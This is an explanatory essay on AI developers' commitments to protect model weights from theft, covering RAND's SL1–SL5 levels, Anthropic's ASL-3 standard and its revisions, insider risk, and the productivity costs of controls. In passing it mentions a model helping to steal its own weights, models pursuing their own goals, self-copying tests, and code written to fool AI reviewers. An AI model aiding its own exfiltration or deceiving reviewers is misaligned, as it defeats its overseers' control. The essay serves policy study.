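# Security commitments in AI developers' safety frameworks, and what happens to them when they become costly

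## What do AI developers promise about protecting their models from theft?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks. In these documents, each developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving competent help with building a biological weapon, and promises particular safeguards for any model that has them. Some of these safeguards are meant to prevent theft. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed protection against unauthorised access to the model among the components they have in common.

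### What a thief gets

A language model is a network of simple calculations containing a huge quantity of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds the network text and adjusts the numbers to improve its output. The finished numbers are the model weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. The weights fit in a file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research nonprofit RAND, put the size of leading models' weights in the terabytes.

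RAND concentrated on weights because they cost a great deal to produce and very little to use. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy of the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of the network) to run it. The computing power costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. These prices are two years old and the models have long been superseded, but the size of the gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact figures.

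A developer that sells access to a model keeps the weights on servers it controls. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs software that screens what users type and what the model answers, keeps logs, and closes accounts. A thief running a copy elsewhere avoids the screening, the logs and the account closures, because they are part of the developer's own systems. Refusal training is stored in the weights, so it is copied with them, but anyone who has the weights can change them again. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that further training could "almost certainly" remove such safeguards for under one per cent of the original training cost. On the GPT-4 figure, that is at most $780,000.

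The developer also cannot undo a theft. If someone discovers a phrase that tricks a model into giving dangerous answers, the developer can patch its own service, but not a stolen copy in someone else's data centre. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral.

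Weights are easier to guard than most secrets. An engineer can leave a company with a training method in her head, and RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, notes that a brief conversation is enough to reveal some insights of this kind. Several terabytes of weights have to leave through a network or on a device, and a company can monitor both. Guarding weights is pointless, though, if the developer publishes them for anyone to download.

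### If, then, or else

Most frameworks are conditional. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), whose author helped develop the idea in 2023, describes the general form. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay releasing or even developing the model if more time is needed to add them.

The essay gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. That ability is the capability threshold. Once a model reaches it, the developer may release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the coaching, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it,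 until it can. Since nobody wants to build a model and then delete it, this probably means halting development once tests show that the model is close to the threshold.

The example contains both deployment safeguards, which protect against a model's users, and security standards, which protect against people who would steal it. Anthropic's 2023 policy made the same distinction between "deployment risks", which come from active use of a model, and "containment risks", which come from possessing one. The company promised to have its deployment safeguards ready before releasing a dangerous model and its security ready before *training* one. A gap in deployment safeguards therefore delays a product, while a gap in security stops the training run and the research that leads to the next model. Anthropic evidently understood this, because it also promised in the policy to manage its finances so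 that it could afford a pause.

Security is also much harder for outsiders to check than a model's refusals. Anyone with an account can try to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and researchers regularly publish their successes. But outsiders can't legally try to steal the weights, and the company has a good reason to keep quiet about how it protects them. When Anthropic published its security plans in October 2024, it kept the description general to avoid helping attackers.

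The Carnegie essay argues that the if-then form appeals to people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive, because those who expect it soon get safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never agree to little more than some testing. This advantage got companies to accept commitments they might otherwise have refused. But it also means a developer has to do little when it makes the promise and much more when a model nears the threshold, which is also when the model is likely to be worth the most. That situation is no longer hypothetical. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its newest model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

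### The RAND security levels

Security engineers need to know which defences would meet a goal such as making it "highly unlikely that a terrorist could obtain the weights". For a report that tried to work this out, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-in. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and with the experts' help scored how feasible each kind of attack would be for each class. They then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the matching class of attacker could plausibly carry out the attack it protects against. After further rounds with the experts, they produced a scale from SL1 to SL5.

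| Level | Attacks that the system should stop | Who is behind them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups for whom the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | "Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Famous criminal hacker groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
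| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies, and the top cyber powers in operations they can mount over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, built on RAND's definition, appeared in May 2026. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but stressed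 that no company had said so publicly.

The levels are expert estimates rather than measurements, and the experts agreed closely only about SL1 and SL2. For the higher levels, opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would keep out everybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND declined to say which models need which level. It offered a rough guide to which measures stop which attackers, and described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that uses the scale in its framework therefore still has to decide how dangerous its model is and how strong an attacker to plan for.

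### Why insiders are a separate problem

RAND's scale first includes insiders at SL3, whose definition names "cybercrime syndicates" or "insider threats". RAND leaves insiders out of its description of SL2, but warns there that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

Despite that "or", RAND's explanation shows that a company must be able to stop both groups to reach SL3. RAND grouped them because robust defence against each takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only in part, and the SL3 list contains everything needed against both. The definition also doesn't distinguish employees who work with the weights every day from those who never touch them, and simply gives "disgruntled employees" as an example.

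An outside attacker has to find a software flaw, steal a password or trick someone, and each step gives the company a chance to notice him. An insider already has a valid login, knows the systems and may need to use the weights for his job, so stronger defenses against outsiders don't stop him. Companies can reduce this risk by letting fewer people near the weights, making those who need the model use an interface that prevents copying, requiring a second person's approval for sensitive actions, and monitoring staff. These measures burden the company's own researchers every working day, and RAND's experts disagreed strongly about them. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access shrinks drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

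The experts disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, even if companies hire people they trust and very few employees steal anything. Defences against insiders may also stop outside hackers, because a hacker who takes over an employee's laptop looks just like that employee to the rest of the system. Insiders may also be working for a foreign intelligence service. RAND's list of attacks includes bribing staff, extorting them, and placing a candidate in a job at the company, all of which such a service can do. A company that plans for insiders and states separately can therefore miss an employee who works for a state.

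### Where the promises came from

AI developers' promises to protect their model weights have covered insider threats from the start. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The companies agreed to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. According to JD Supra's legal summary, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, they would treat the weights as "core intellectual property", limit access to people whose jobs required it, and set up a robust programme to detect insider threats.

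The commitments covered models more powerful than any then on the market and asked for the same protection however dangerous such a model turned out to be, so they had no if-then structure. They also had no enforcement mechanism. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, reported that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

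Two months later Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, with advice from ARC Evals (now METR). The policy required stronger security for more capable models, which it sorted into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. For its models of the time, at ASL-2, Anthropic promised protection against opportunistic attackers. For ASL-3, it promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal a model and that states could do so only at significant expense. The specific measures, based on a draft of RAND's report, included controls to stop any employee from acting alone. Anthropic also sketched how far security might have to go at ASL-4, where theft should be prohibitively costly for a state "even with the help of a significant number of employees and the model itself." It labelled this an early guess, so it was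 never a commitment.

The conditional form spread to other companies in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to a common text at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of that text, has two passages on theft. One repeats the White House language about insider threats and unreleased weights almost word for word. The other requires each company to explain how it will keep risks below thresholds that it sets, through measures such as "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". The signatories did not specify how robust these controls must be, or against whom. They did promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also agreed that their approaches "may evolve",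 provided they explained the changes publicly.

Anthropic's first policy likewise let its board of directors amend the text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body Anthropic created to look after its public mission, as long as the company published the change before acting on it. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report to the board every quarter on any failures to follow the policy. The security appendix called for some outside checks, including mandatory external reviews and SOC 2, a standard audit of how a company protects data, but the policy named no outsider to judge whether Anthropic was keeping its promises as a whole.

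In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal, which seems right. In the new version of the policy it extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That is a sensible reason, and the company disclosed the lapse itself. But the same company had set the deadline, missed it, assessed the miss and moved the deadline. By May 2026 it had published eight versions of the policy. A developer that promises a security standard also decides what the standard means, whether it has met it, and whether to keep it, and a security standard can be much more expensive to meet than a testing deadline.

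## What did Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard require?

Anthropic published two versions of its ASL-3 Security Standard, in September 2023 and October 2024, and left the second unchanged when it revised other parts of the policy in March 2025. It has since reorganised the policy, and the contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, shows ASLs only in an appendix of notes. The older wording is still needed to judge whether Anthropic later weakened its promise.

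Until a model came near a dangerous threshold, it needed only ASL-2 security. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), that meant security that could probably stop most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic had to review its suppliers' security, log visitors, train all staff, tie each person's access to their job, keep copies of the weights on a few approved systems, and bring in outside reviewers. Most well-run technology companies do something similar. The 2023 list had also included protection against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers, but the company dropped it in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains that models at this level were not yet dangerous enough for copying to matter.

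### From a list of controls to an outcome

In 2023, Anthropic described ASL-3 security mostly as measures it would take. Employees would use managed interfaces to access the model weights instead of downloading them, and would know that the company monitored them. Their computers would run only approved software. The company would sweep its premises for intruders, set up decoys for hackers, and keep a dedicated red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses) with ongoing access to designs and code. To guard against insiders, it would "require multi-party controls", so that nobody could complete a sensitive action alone.

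An auditor could check many of these requirements, such as whether an engineer acting alone can copy the weights. Others were vaguer, such as "Cloud network infrastructure must follow secure design patterns." Anthropic called the list a preview and promised a fuller one after RAND published its report on securing weights.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the list of required security measures with a requirement to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

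| | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, terrorists, industrial spies | "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" | "highly protected" against most attempts |
| States | Cannot steal weights "without significant expense" | Out of scope if they specifically target Anthropic |
| Employees | Multi-party controls; encouragement to report risks | "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" |
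| Access to weights | Through managed interfaces, not downloads | Minimised and monitored (an expectation) |
| Security staff | "funding for substantial capacity" | Roughly 5-10% of employees (an expectation) |

Anthropic explained in the changelog that it wanted requirements that were "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more about risks and defences. This is reasonable, because a company that follows a two-year-old list exactly may spend money on a control that a better one has made unnecessary. But "highly protected" has no defined test, and Anthropic itself would decide whether the term applied.

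Zach Stein-Perlman, who was comparing AI companies' commitments, made roughly this complaint in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He found the new security text vaguer than the old, and more about themes than specific promises. He pointed out that RAND had published its report in May but Anthropic had never published its fuller list. He also doubted that the policy would pass what he called the LeCun test, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about catastrophic AI risk. A policy passes if it would be good enough for other companies to adopt, including those that don't share its authors' worries.

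SaferAI, a group that assesses these policies, claimed that the security standard as a whole had become weaker. Stein-Perlman disagreed when a commenter on his post relayed this charge, but he added that both versions were "quite vague". Another commenter argued that the new text was clearer about the important things: which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it would validate its defences. Stein-Perlman then changed his mind about the missing specifics. He wrote that companies don't yet know which measures will be best, so a promise to install particular ones would waste resources. He still thought that strong versions of a promise that leaves the measures open needed external auditors.

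The change in the row on states is harder to defend. In 2023 Anthropic promised to make theft expensive even for governments. In 2024 it excluded governments that target the company from that promise, which it described as clarifying the scope. The change may weaken security only slightly, since defences that stop criminals also make theft more expensive for governments, but Anthropic was no longer committed to that result.

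On the day of the new policy, Anthropic also published a description, labelled "non-binding", of the specific safeguards it planned for ASL-3. They included multi-party authorisation for access to weights, a control against an employee acting alone that had previously been a commitment. An employee would get temporary access only after giving a justification, using a hardware security device and obtaining a colleague's approval.

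### Which models triggered the standard

In version 2.1, Anthropic had two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. A model reached CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic compared what they could do with the model against what they could do with the online resources available in 2023, assuming funding and up to a year. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

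For CBRN-3, Anthropic also required the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, because the danger comes from users as well as from people who steal the model. For AI R&D-4, it required the security standard and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk from models pursuing their own goals to an acceptable level.

The 2023 policy would have triggered ASL-3 earlier, once a model passed half of a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours and resemble steps towards a model copying itself and surviving on its own. In 2024 Anthropic demoted this ability to a "checkpoint" that called for more testing, and aimed to be at or close to ASL-3 security by the time a model reached it. The company said it no longer believed such abilities needed the full standard at the levels it had first considered.

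The March 2025 revision, version 2.1, also changed the security required for models that can do AI research. Version 2.0 had a single threshold, which covered both replacing a junior researcher and dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic set ASL-3 security as the minimum and expected to need protection against states as well, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Version 2.1 split the threshold in two and kept protection against states only for dramatic acceleration. ASL-3 security was now enough for a model that could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic presented this as clarification, but it lowered the security that a reader of version 2.0 would have expected for such a model.

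### Which thieves Anthropic had to stop

The second text required Anthropic to protect its model weights against activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. Anthropic also had to stop state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, such as sending the same malicious email to thousands of companies.

The standard did not require Anthropic to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, for instance with new attack chains (series of flaws exploited one after another) or by compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have the backing or resources of a state and can build attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. The 2023 policy had already excluded these groups.

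Anthropic justified the exclusions by arguing that further testing should confirm that the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. That makes sense for biological weapons, because a government with its own weapons programme gains little from a model that mainly helps people with undergraduate-level training. Anthropic had a separate threshold, CBRN-4, for models that would help such a programme. The argument is weaker if the government loses control of the stolen copy or passes it to a group that does need that help. It is weaker still for AI research, where a state with a lagging AI industry might benefit greatly from a model that can do a junior researcher's work.

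In a footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" but excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people whom a government has recruited or coerced. The footnote fits awkwardly with the main text, which excludes targeted state attacks altogether and gives "insider compromise" as an example. If a foreign agency clumsily bribed an engineer, the footnote would leave him in scope because he is not highly sophisticated, but the main text seems to put the operation out of scope. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of its CEO or its Responsible Scaling Officer and try to clarify the wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote this footnote in May 2025.

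### The four criteria

Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria to meet the standard. The first was threat modelling, which means working out who might attack, what they would be after and how they would get in. Anthropic suggested using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use, and had to plan how it would revise the threat model over time.

Under the security frameworks criterion, Anthropic had to follow industry standards and extend them where necessary. This criterion covered most of the actual defences, including encryption, physical security, limits on access to the weights, checks on the software and hardware used to build models, monitoring, and traps for intruders. It also required Anthropic to follow existing guidance where appropriate, including RAND's report. Nearly all of the detail comes after the words "We expect", so Anthropic could omit an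 item without clearly breaking the policy.

The only number in the four criteria has the same status. Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would take roughly 5-10% of its employees, in security or "security-adjacent" jobs. Stein-Perlman noticed that the company had already put the share at around 8% in May 2024, five months before it published the standard. Anthropic could therefore stay within the range without raising the share, though it would have to keep hiring security staff as it grew.

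The wording on audits is oddly modest, since Anthropic only had to "develop plans" to audit its security programme and to share the findings with management. It expected these audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling, spot checks on whether the controls worked, and regular test attacks by well-known outside experts with a record in hacking competitions. A company that did all this would learn a lot about its weaknesses, but the public would not learn about them.

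An Anthropic employee replied to Stein-Perlman that no third party could yet carry out the kind of audit he wanted, and called it a "fabricated option". Someone from METR, the testing nonprofit, disagreed, writing that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity. Stein-Perlman added that auditors could look at security as well as models. The employee's reply is less convincing for security audits, since Anthropic itself expected to hire independent experts to test its defences.

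Finally, Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the other criteria in third-party environments, where a partner, such as a major cloud company, runs them on its own systems and may have different safeguards.

### Who decided

Staff first had to write a Safeguards Report, which set out the measures and argued that they met the standard. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made what Anthropic called "the ultimate determination". Before going ahead, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, neither of which had to approve the decision. The two executives had to approve the safeguards again at least once a year.

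Anthropic would ask internal and external experts for feedback, generally to improve its future methods. On high-stakes issues, it would "likely" ask them before deciding. It promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2. It also promised to commission a third-party review about once a year, but the review would only cover whether Anthropic had followed its procedures.

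When Anthropic announced the 2024 version, it named Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, as the new Responsible Scaling Officer, replacing another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. One reader objected in the comments on the announcement that a CEO has a huge incentive to release models because holding one back might endanger the company. Another replied that the executives could only accept or reject a case that staff had already made. That does limit the executives' power, but the staff making the case work for them.

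### If security was not ready

In this situation Anthropic could use interim measures, as long as they gave "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard and differed only in being faster or simpler to put in place. Its example was storing the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. If no interim measure was good enough, it would delete the weights. It also promised not to train other equally or more capable models until ASL-3 security was in place.

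This was stricter in one respect than the 2023 text, under which Anthropic would lock down the weights and convene senior staff to decide whether the danger merited deleting them. But the newer text dropped the requirement for a detailed post-mortem and set no time limit on interim measures. A commenter on Anthropic's announcement worried that the company could rely on interim measures more or less indefinitely.

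Suppose Anthropic trains a model, M, with more than four times the effective compute of the last model it fully tested. (Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as more computing power.) This triggers a full assessment, in which staff test a version of M without refusal training, as a thief might use it. They find that it gives science graduates some real help with a biological weapon but also makes serious mistakes. They can't establish that M has reached CBRN-3 or show that it is safely below it.

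Anthropic then had to act as though M had crossed the threshold. This caution under uncertainty is probably the best feature of the procedure. Anthropic foresaw that, for a substantial period, it might have models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold but that it could not show were below it.

Now suppose that some engineers can still copy M's weights without anyone's approval, so Anthropic can't argue that it meets the security standard. Anthropic could move M to an isolated network with very few users, if the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer agreed that this was as safe as the full standard. They would have to tell the board and the Trust. Most researchers would lose access to M, and Anthropic would find the model hard to sell.

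Meanwhile, a larger model, N, is in training. Staff regularly compare its abilities with M's and have to stop training when N catches up. Anthropic can resume once it has ASL-3 security sufficient for N, even if the deployment safeguards are unfinished. If the isolated network is not safe enough, the company has to delete M and write off its training cost.

Anthropic could avoid these requirements without breaking the policy, because it could change the policy itself. The 2023 version allowed a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. From 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would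 then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The commitment therefore depended partly on how careful Anthropic's competitors were.

### The lapses of the first year

All four lapses that Anthropic reported in October 2024 concerned tests of its models, not its security. But Anthropic uses those tests to decide when the security standard applies, so a test that underestimates a model's capabilities leaves its weights with weaker protection.

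One round of tests finished three days late. Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, though the policy's ambiguous wording could be read as requiring an update. Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to trigger a warning well before a model became dangerous.

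Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps, and to the other three lapses at least partly by changing the rules. It lengthened the testing interval, stopped specifying the tests in advance and dropped the fixed safety margin.

Stein-Perlman did not believe Anthropic's statement that it had probably not underestimated its models by much, although he agreed that better testing would probably not have shown them crossing a threshold. He also accused the company of misdescribing the change to its autonomy test, and of earlier passing off a real threshold as a warning line. An Anthropic employee and another reader reviewed the old policy and the test report with him. The reader found the wording confusing and thought the warning line might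 be a bad one, but concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. Stein-Perlman apologised and withdrew the accusation.

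## What does it cost to meet such a standard?

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons of mass destruction and Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold that requires the standard. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main security measures, which are among more than 100 new controls, but does not give the cost of any of them.

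Meeting such a standard takes money for staff and equipment. It also takes researchers' time, which is harder to count because it isn't invoiced.

### Limits on outgoing data

The control Anthropic considered most unusual was a limit on how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, even someone who has already broken in would need a long time to copy them out, and the abnormal traffic gives security staff a chance to notice and block it.

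If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, a thief can copy them in about 5.6 hours at 100 megabytes a second, or in about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

But legitimate traffic has to fit under the same limit. At 1 megabyte a second, less than 87 gigabytes can leave the secure systems in a day. A researcher studying the model's internal workings might record 10,000 two-byte numbers for each token it reads. A million tokens would then produce 20 gigabytes, which would take 5.6 hours to export if nobody else were using the connection. Sending the whole model to another data centre would take the company 23 days too, so it needs a separate route for approved copies and must guard that route as well.

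The 23-day estimate is also optimistic. RAND warned that a thief could copy the weights at lower precision, or take only part of them, and still have a dangerous model. It advised companies to assume that a thief needs to copy a tenth of the full size or less. At a tenth, the theft takes 2.3 days, and to get back to 23 the company would have to cut the limit, and its researchers' traffic, by another factor of ten.

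The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about bandwidth limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful. The harm probably depends partly on the work. Someone who only reads the model's answers needs a few kilobytes a page and would hardly notice the limits, while someone who exports recordings of its internal states would notice immediately. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests processing data inside the secure area and sending out only the results. That saves bandwidth, but researchers then have to bring their analysis tools inside.

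In its announcement, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and gave no figure for them. It expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. The company also reported that having to find out how data was leaving its systems made it better at detecting attacks. Some of this work would therefore have been worth paying for anyway.

### Approval by a second person

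Anthropic discussed two-person approval in a July 2023 post. By May 2025, an automated system enforced it for every employee who needed access to the model weights, with permissions that expire automatically.

This stops a hacker who has taken over one employee's account, or an employee acting alone. It doesn't stop two employees working together, and it doesn't help much if colleagues approve requests without reading them.

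Requiring approval for access to the weights slows work that needs them. If a training run fails at three in the morning, the engineer who wants to inspect the model needs a colleague who is awake to approve it. An experiment that runs longer than its approved access needs a new request. Employees who only use the model to write code or answer questions are not affected, so the total delay depends on how many people need direct access and how often.

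That number may be large, because researchers' usual tools assume direct access. RAND noted that popular software for debugging models, and for studying how they work internally, gives the user all the weights, which its SL3 benchmark forbids. RAND offered companies three ways around this:

- Researchers can use interfaces that the security team has certified as hard to abuse.
- They can run any code they like in an environment that strictly limits how much data comes out.
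- They can work freely on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

For the second option, RAND suggested a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, so the 20-gigabyte recording in the example above would use up 20 months of quota. The isolated room is the most flexible option, but RAND said it costs more and is harder to scale.

### Approved software and reviewed code

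Anthropic also stopped its employees' devices from running programs it had not approved. This blocks simpler malicious software, such as a program hidden in an email attachment, although an attacker may still find a way to misuse an approved program. It also makes trying new tools slower. AI researchers rely heavily on open-source software that changes all the time, and somebody has to approve a new program before a researcher can find out whether it is useful.

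For code repositories that hold weights or security systems, Anthropic required extra reviews and cryptographic signatures on changes, and assigned teams to own critical files. These rules make it harder for an attacker to insert malicious code into its systems, but they also delay legitimate changes, including urgent repairs.

Anthropic wrote that it had done this "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", in part because its model Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. The claim is plausible, though the draft SL5 standard warns that attackers may write code designed to fool AI reviewers.

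The claim about speed applies to changes to code, not to the whole standard. Anthropic was still using preliminary bandwidth limits, and its list of future work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. A control costs less while people can get around it, so the company had postponed some of the cost. Its experience in May 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what the finished version costs.

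### Security staff

In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expected 5-10% of employees to work on security, which would be 50 to 100 people in a company of 1,000. It reported 5.2% in May 2025, including "security-adjacent" roles, but did not give a headcount.

The figure is near the bottom of the range, and well below the roughly 8% Anthropic had given a year earlier, before it had to meet the standard. The team didn't necessarily shrink. The share would fall this much if a company grew by half and hired no security staff, or if it quadrupled and its security team grew 2.6 times. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger, so Anthropic only just passed it. RAND didn't mention counting adjacent roles.

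Nor can the salaries all be charged to ASL-3, since Anthropic's security programme also covers customer data and other company secrets.

Lost time could cost more than the security team does. In the company of 1,000, suppose 50 people work on security and the controls slow the other 950 by 5%. The company then loses about 48 person-years of work every year, nearly as much as the security team's 50. If the slowdown is 1%, it loses fewer than ten. Nobody can say whether the standard is cheap without knowing which slowdown is closer to the real one.

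### What each RAND level adds

RAND wrote that cost and effort "rise significantly" from one level to the next, but it gave no dollar estimates. Its benchmarks show what a company would have to change.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Machines that no other organisation shares | Physically separate installations with special-purpose hardware at every connection | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof devices that nobody has built |
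| Data leaving | Strict limits on some kinds of access | Hardware limit on all connections, for example 5% of the weights' size a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, with several people approving each transfer |
| People | At most 100 with output-limited access, 50 on an isolated network and 20 able to copy weights | No one person, or pair, able to reach the machines without further approval | Armed guards; nobody works on the system alone |
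| Software | Two people approve changes to sensitive code | Only vetted programs; at least 24 hours to review changes to the code that controls access to weights | Written in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff | About 100 people or more, at least ten with hands-on experience of state attackers | Also a dedicated team searching for unknown software flaws |

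For a company moving from SL3 to SL4, changing how everyone outside the security team works is a bigger burden than hiring. A company of 5,000 that meets the 5% benchmark already has 250 security staff, more than twice what RAND suggests for SL4, though it may struggle to find ten with the right experience. RAND expected SL4 to require "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the lower levels. At SL4, the security team can veto products and working practices, and the company has to put preventing leaks ahead of speed.

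For the 2-terabyte model, the bandwidth limit of 5% a year is 100 gigabytes, or about 3 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 500 words of English a second for everybody using that copy of the model, far too little for a large data centre serving customers. RAND allows many protected installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit, so a company could split up its service, but it would then have more installations to build and guard. RAND said the right threshold needs more research.

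SL4 would also disrupt the supply of computing power and software. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the necessary isolation. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software. Securing them or writing replacements would take a "very significant effort".

RAND's experts disagreed most about the drawbacks and benefits of SL4 and SL5 measures that would badly hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. This is compatible with Anthropic's more optimistic account, because Anthropic was describing a standard that did not require protection against states targeting the company.

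### Why nobody can buy SL5 yet

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A company would need equipment that does not exist, such as a sealed device that can run and adjust a model but can never output its weights. The company would probably also need help from national security agencies.

The draft SL5 standard gives more detail on how researchers would work. They could not write and run code interactively in the areas that hold the weights, and someone would have to test and sign every program before it ran there. Nobody could bring a phone or wireless device into these areas. Each area would have to be within a single facility, so a company training one model across several sites might have to carry encrypted drives between them, perhaps once a day. The draft acknowledges that such training may be infeasible. It also says that existing AI chips lack some of the necessary protections,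 and that private companies probably cannot vet employees well enough without the government.

Some of this takes years. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. To have that option, they must start on buildings and chips now. This is awkward for if-then commitments, because by the time a model approaches a threshold, it is too late to start designing a chip. A company that waits until then will have to either pause for a long time or break its commitment.

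Forecasts of how long this will take are rough. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that SL5 will take up to five years of research and development and massive investment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Nevo, an author of the RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. SL4 has had less attention, but Thiergart guessed in her 2025 talk, *Security*, that a few of the most advanced developers might be starting on parts of it.

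### What the companies keep to themselves

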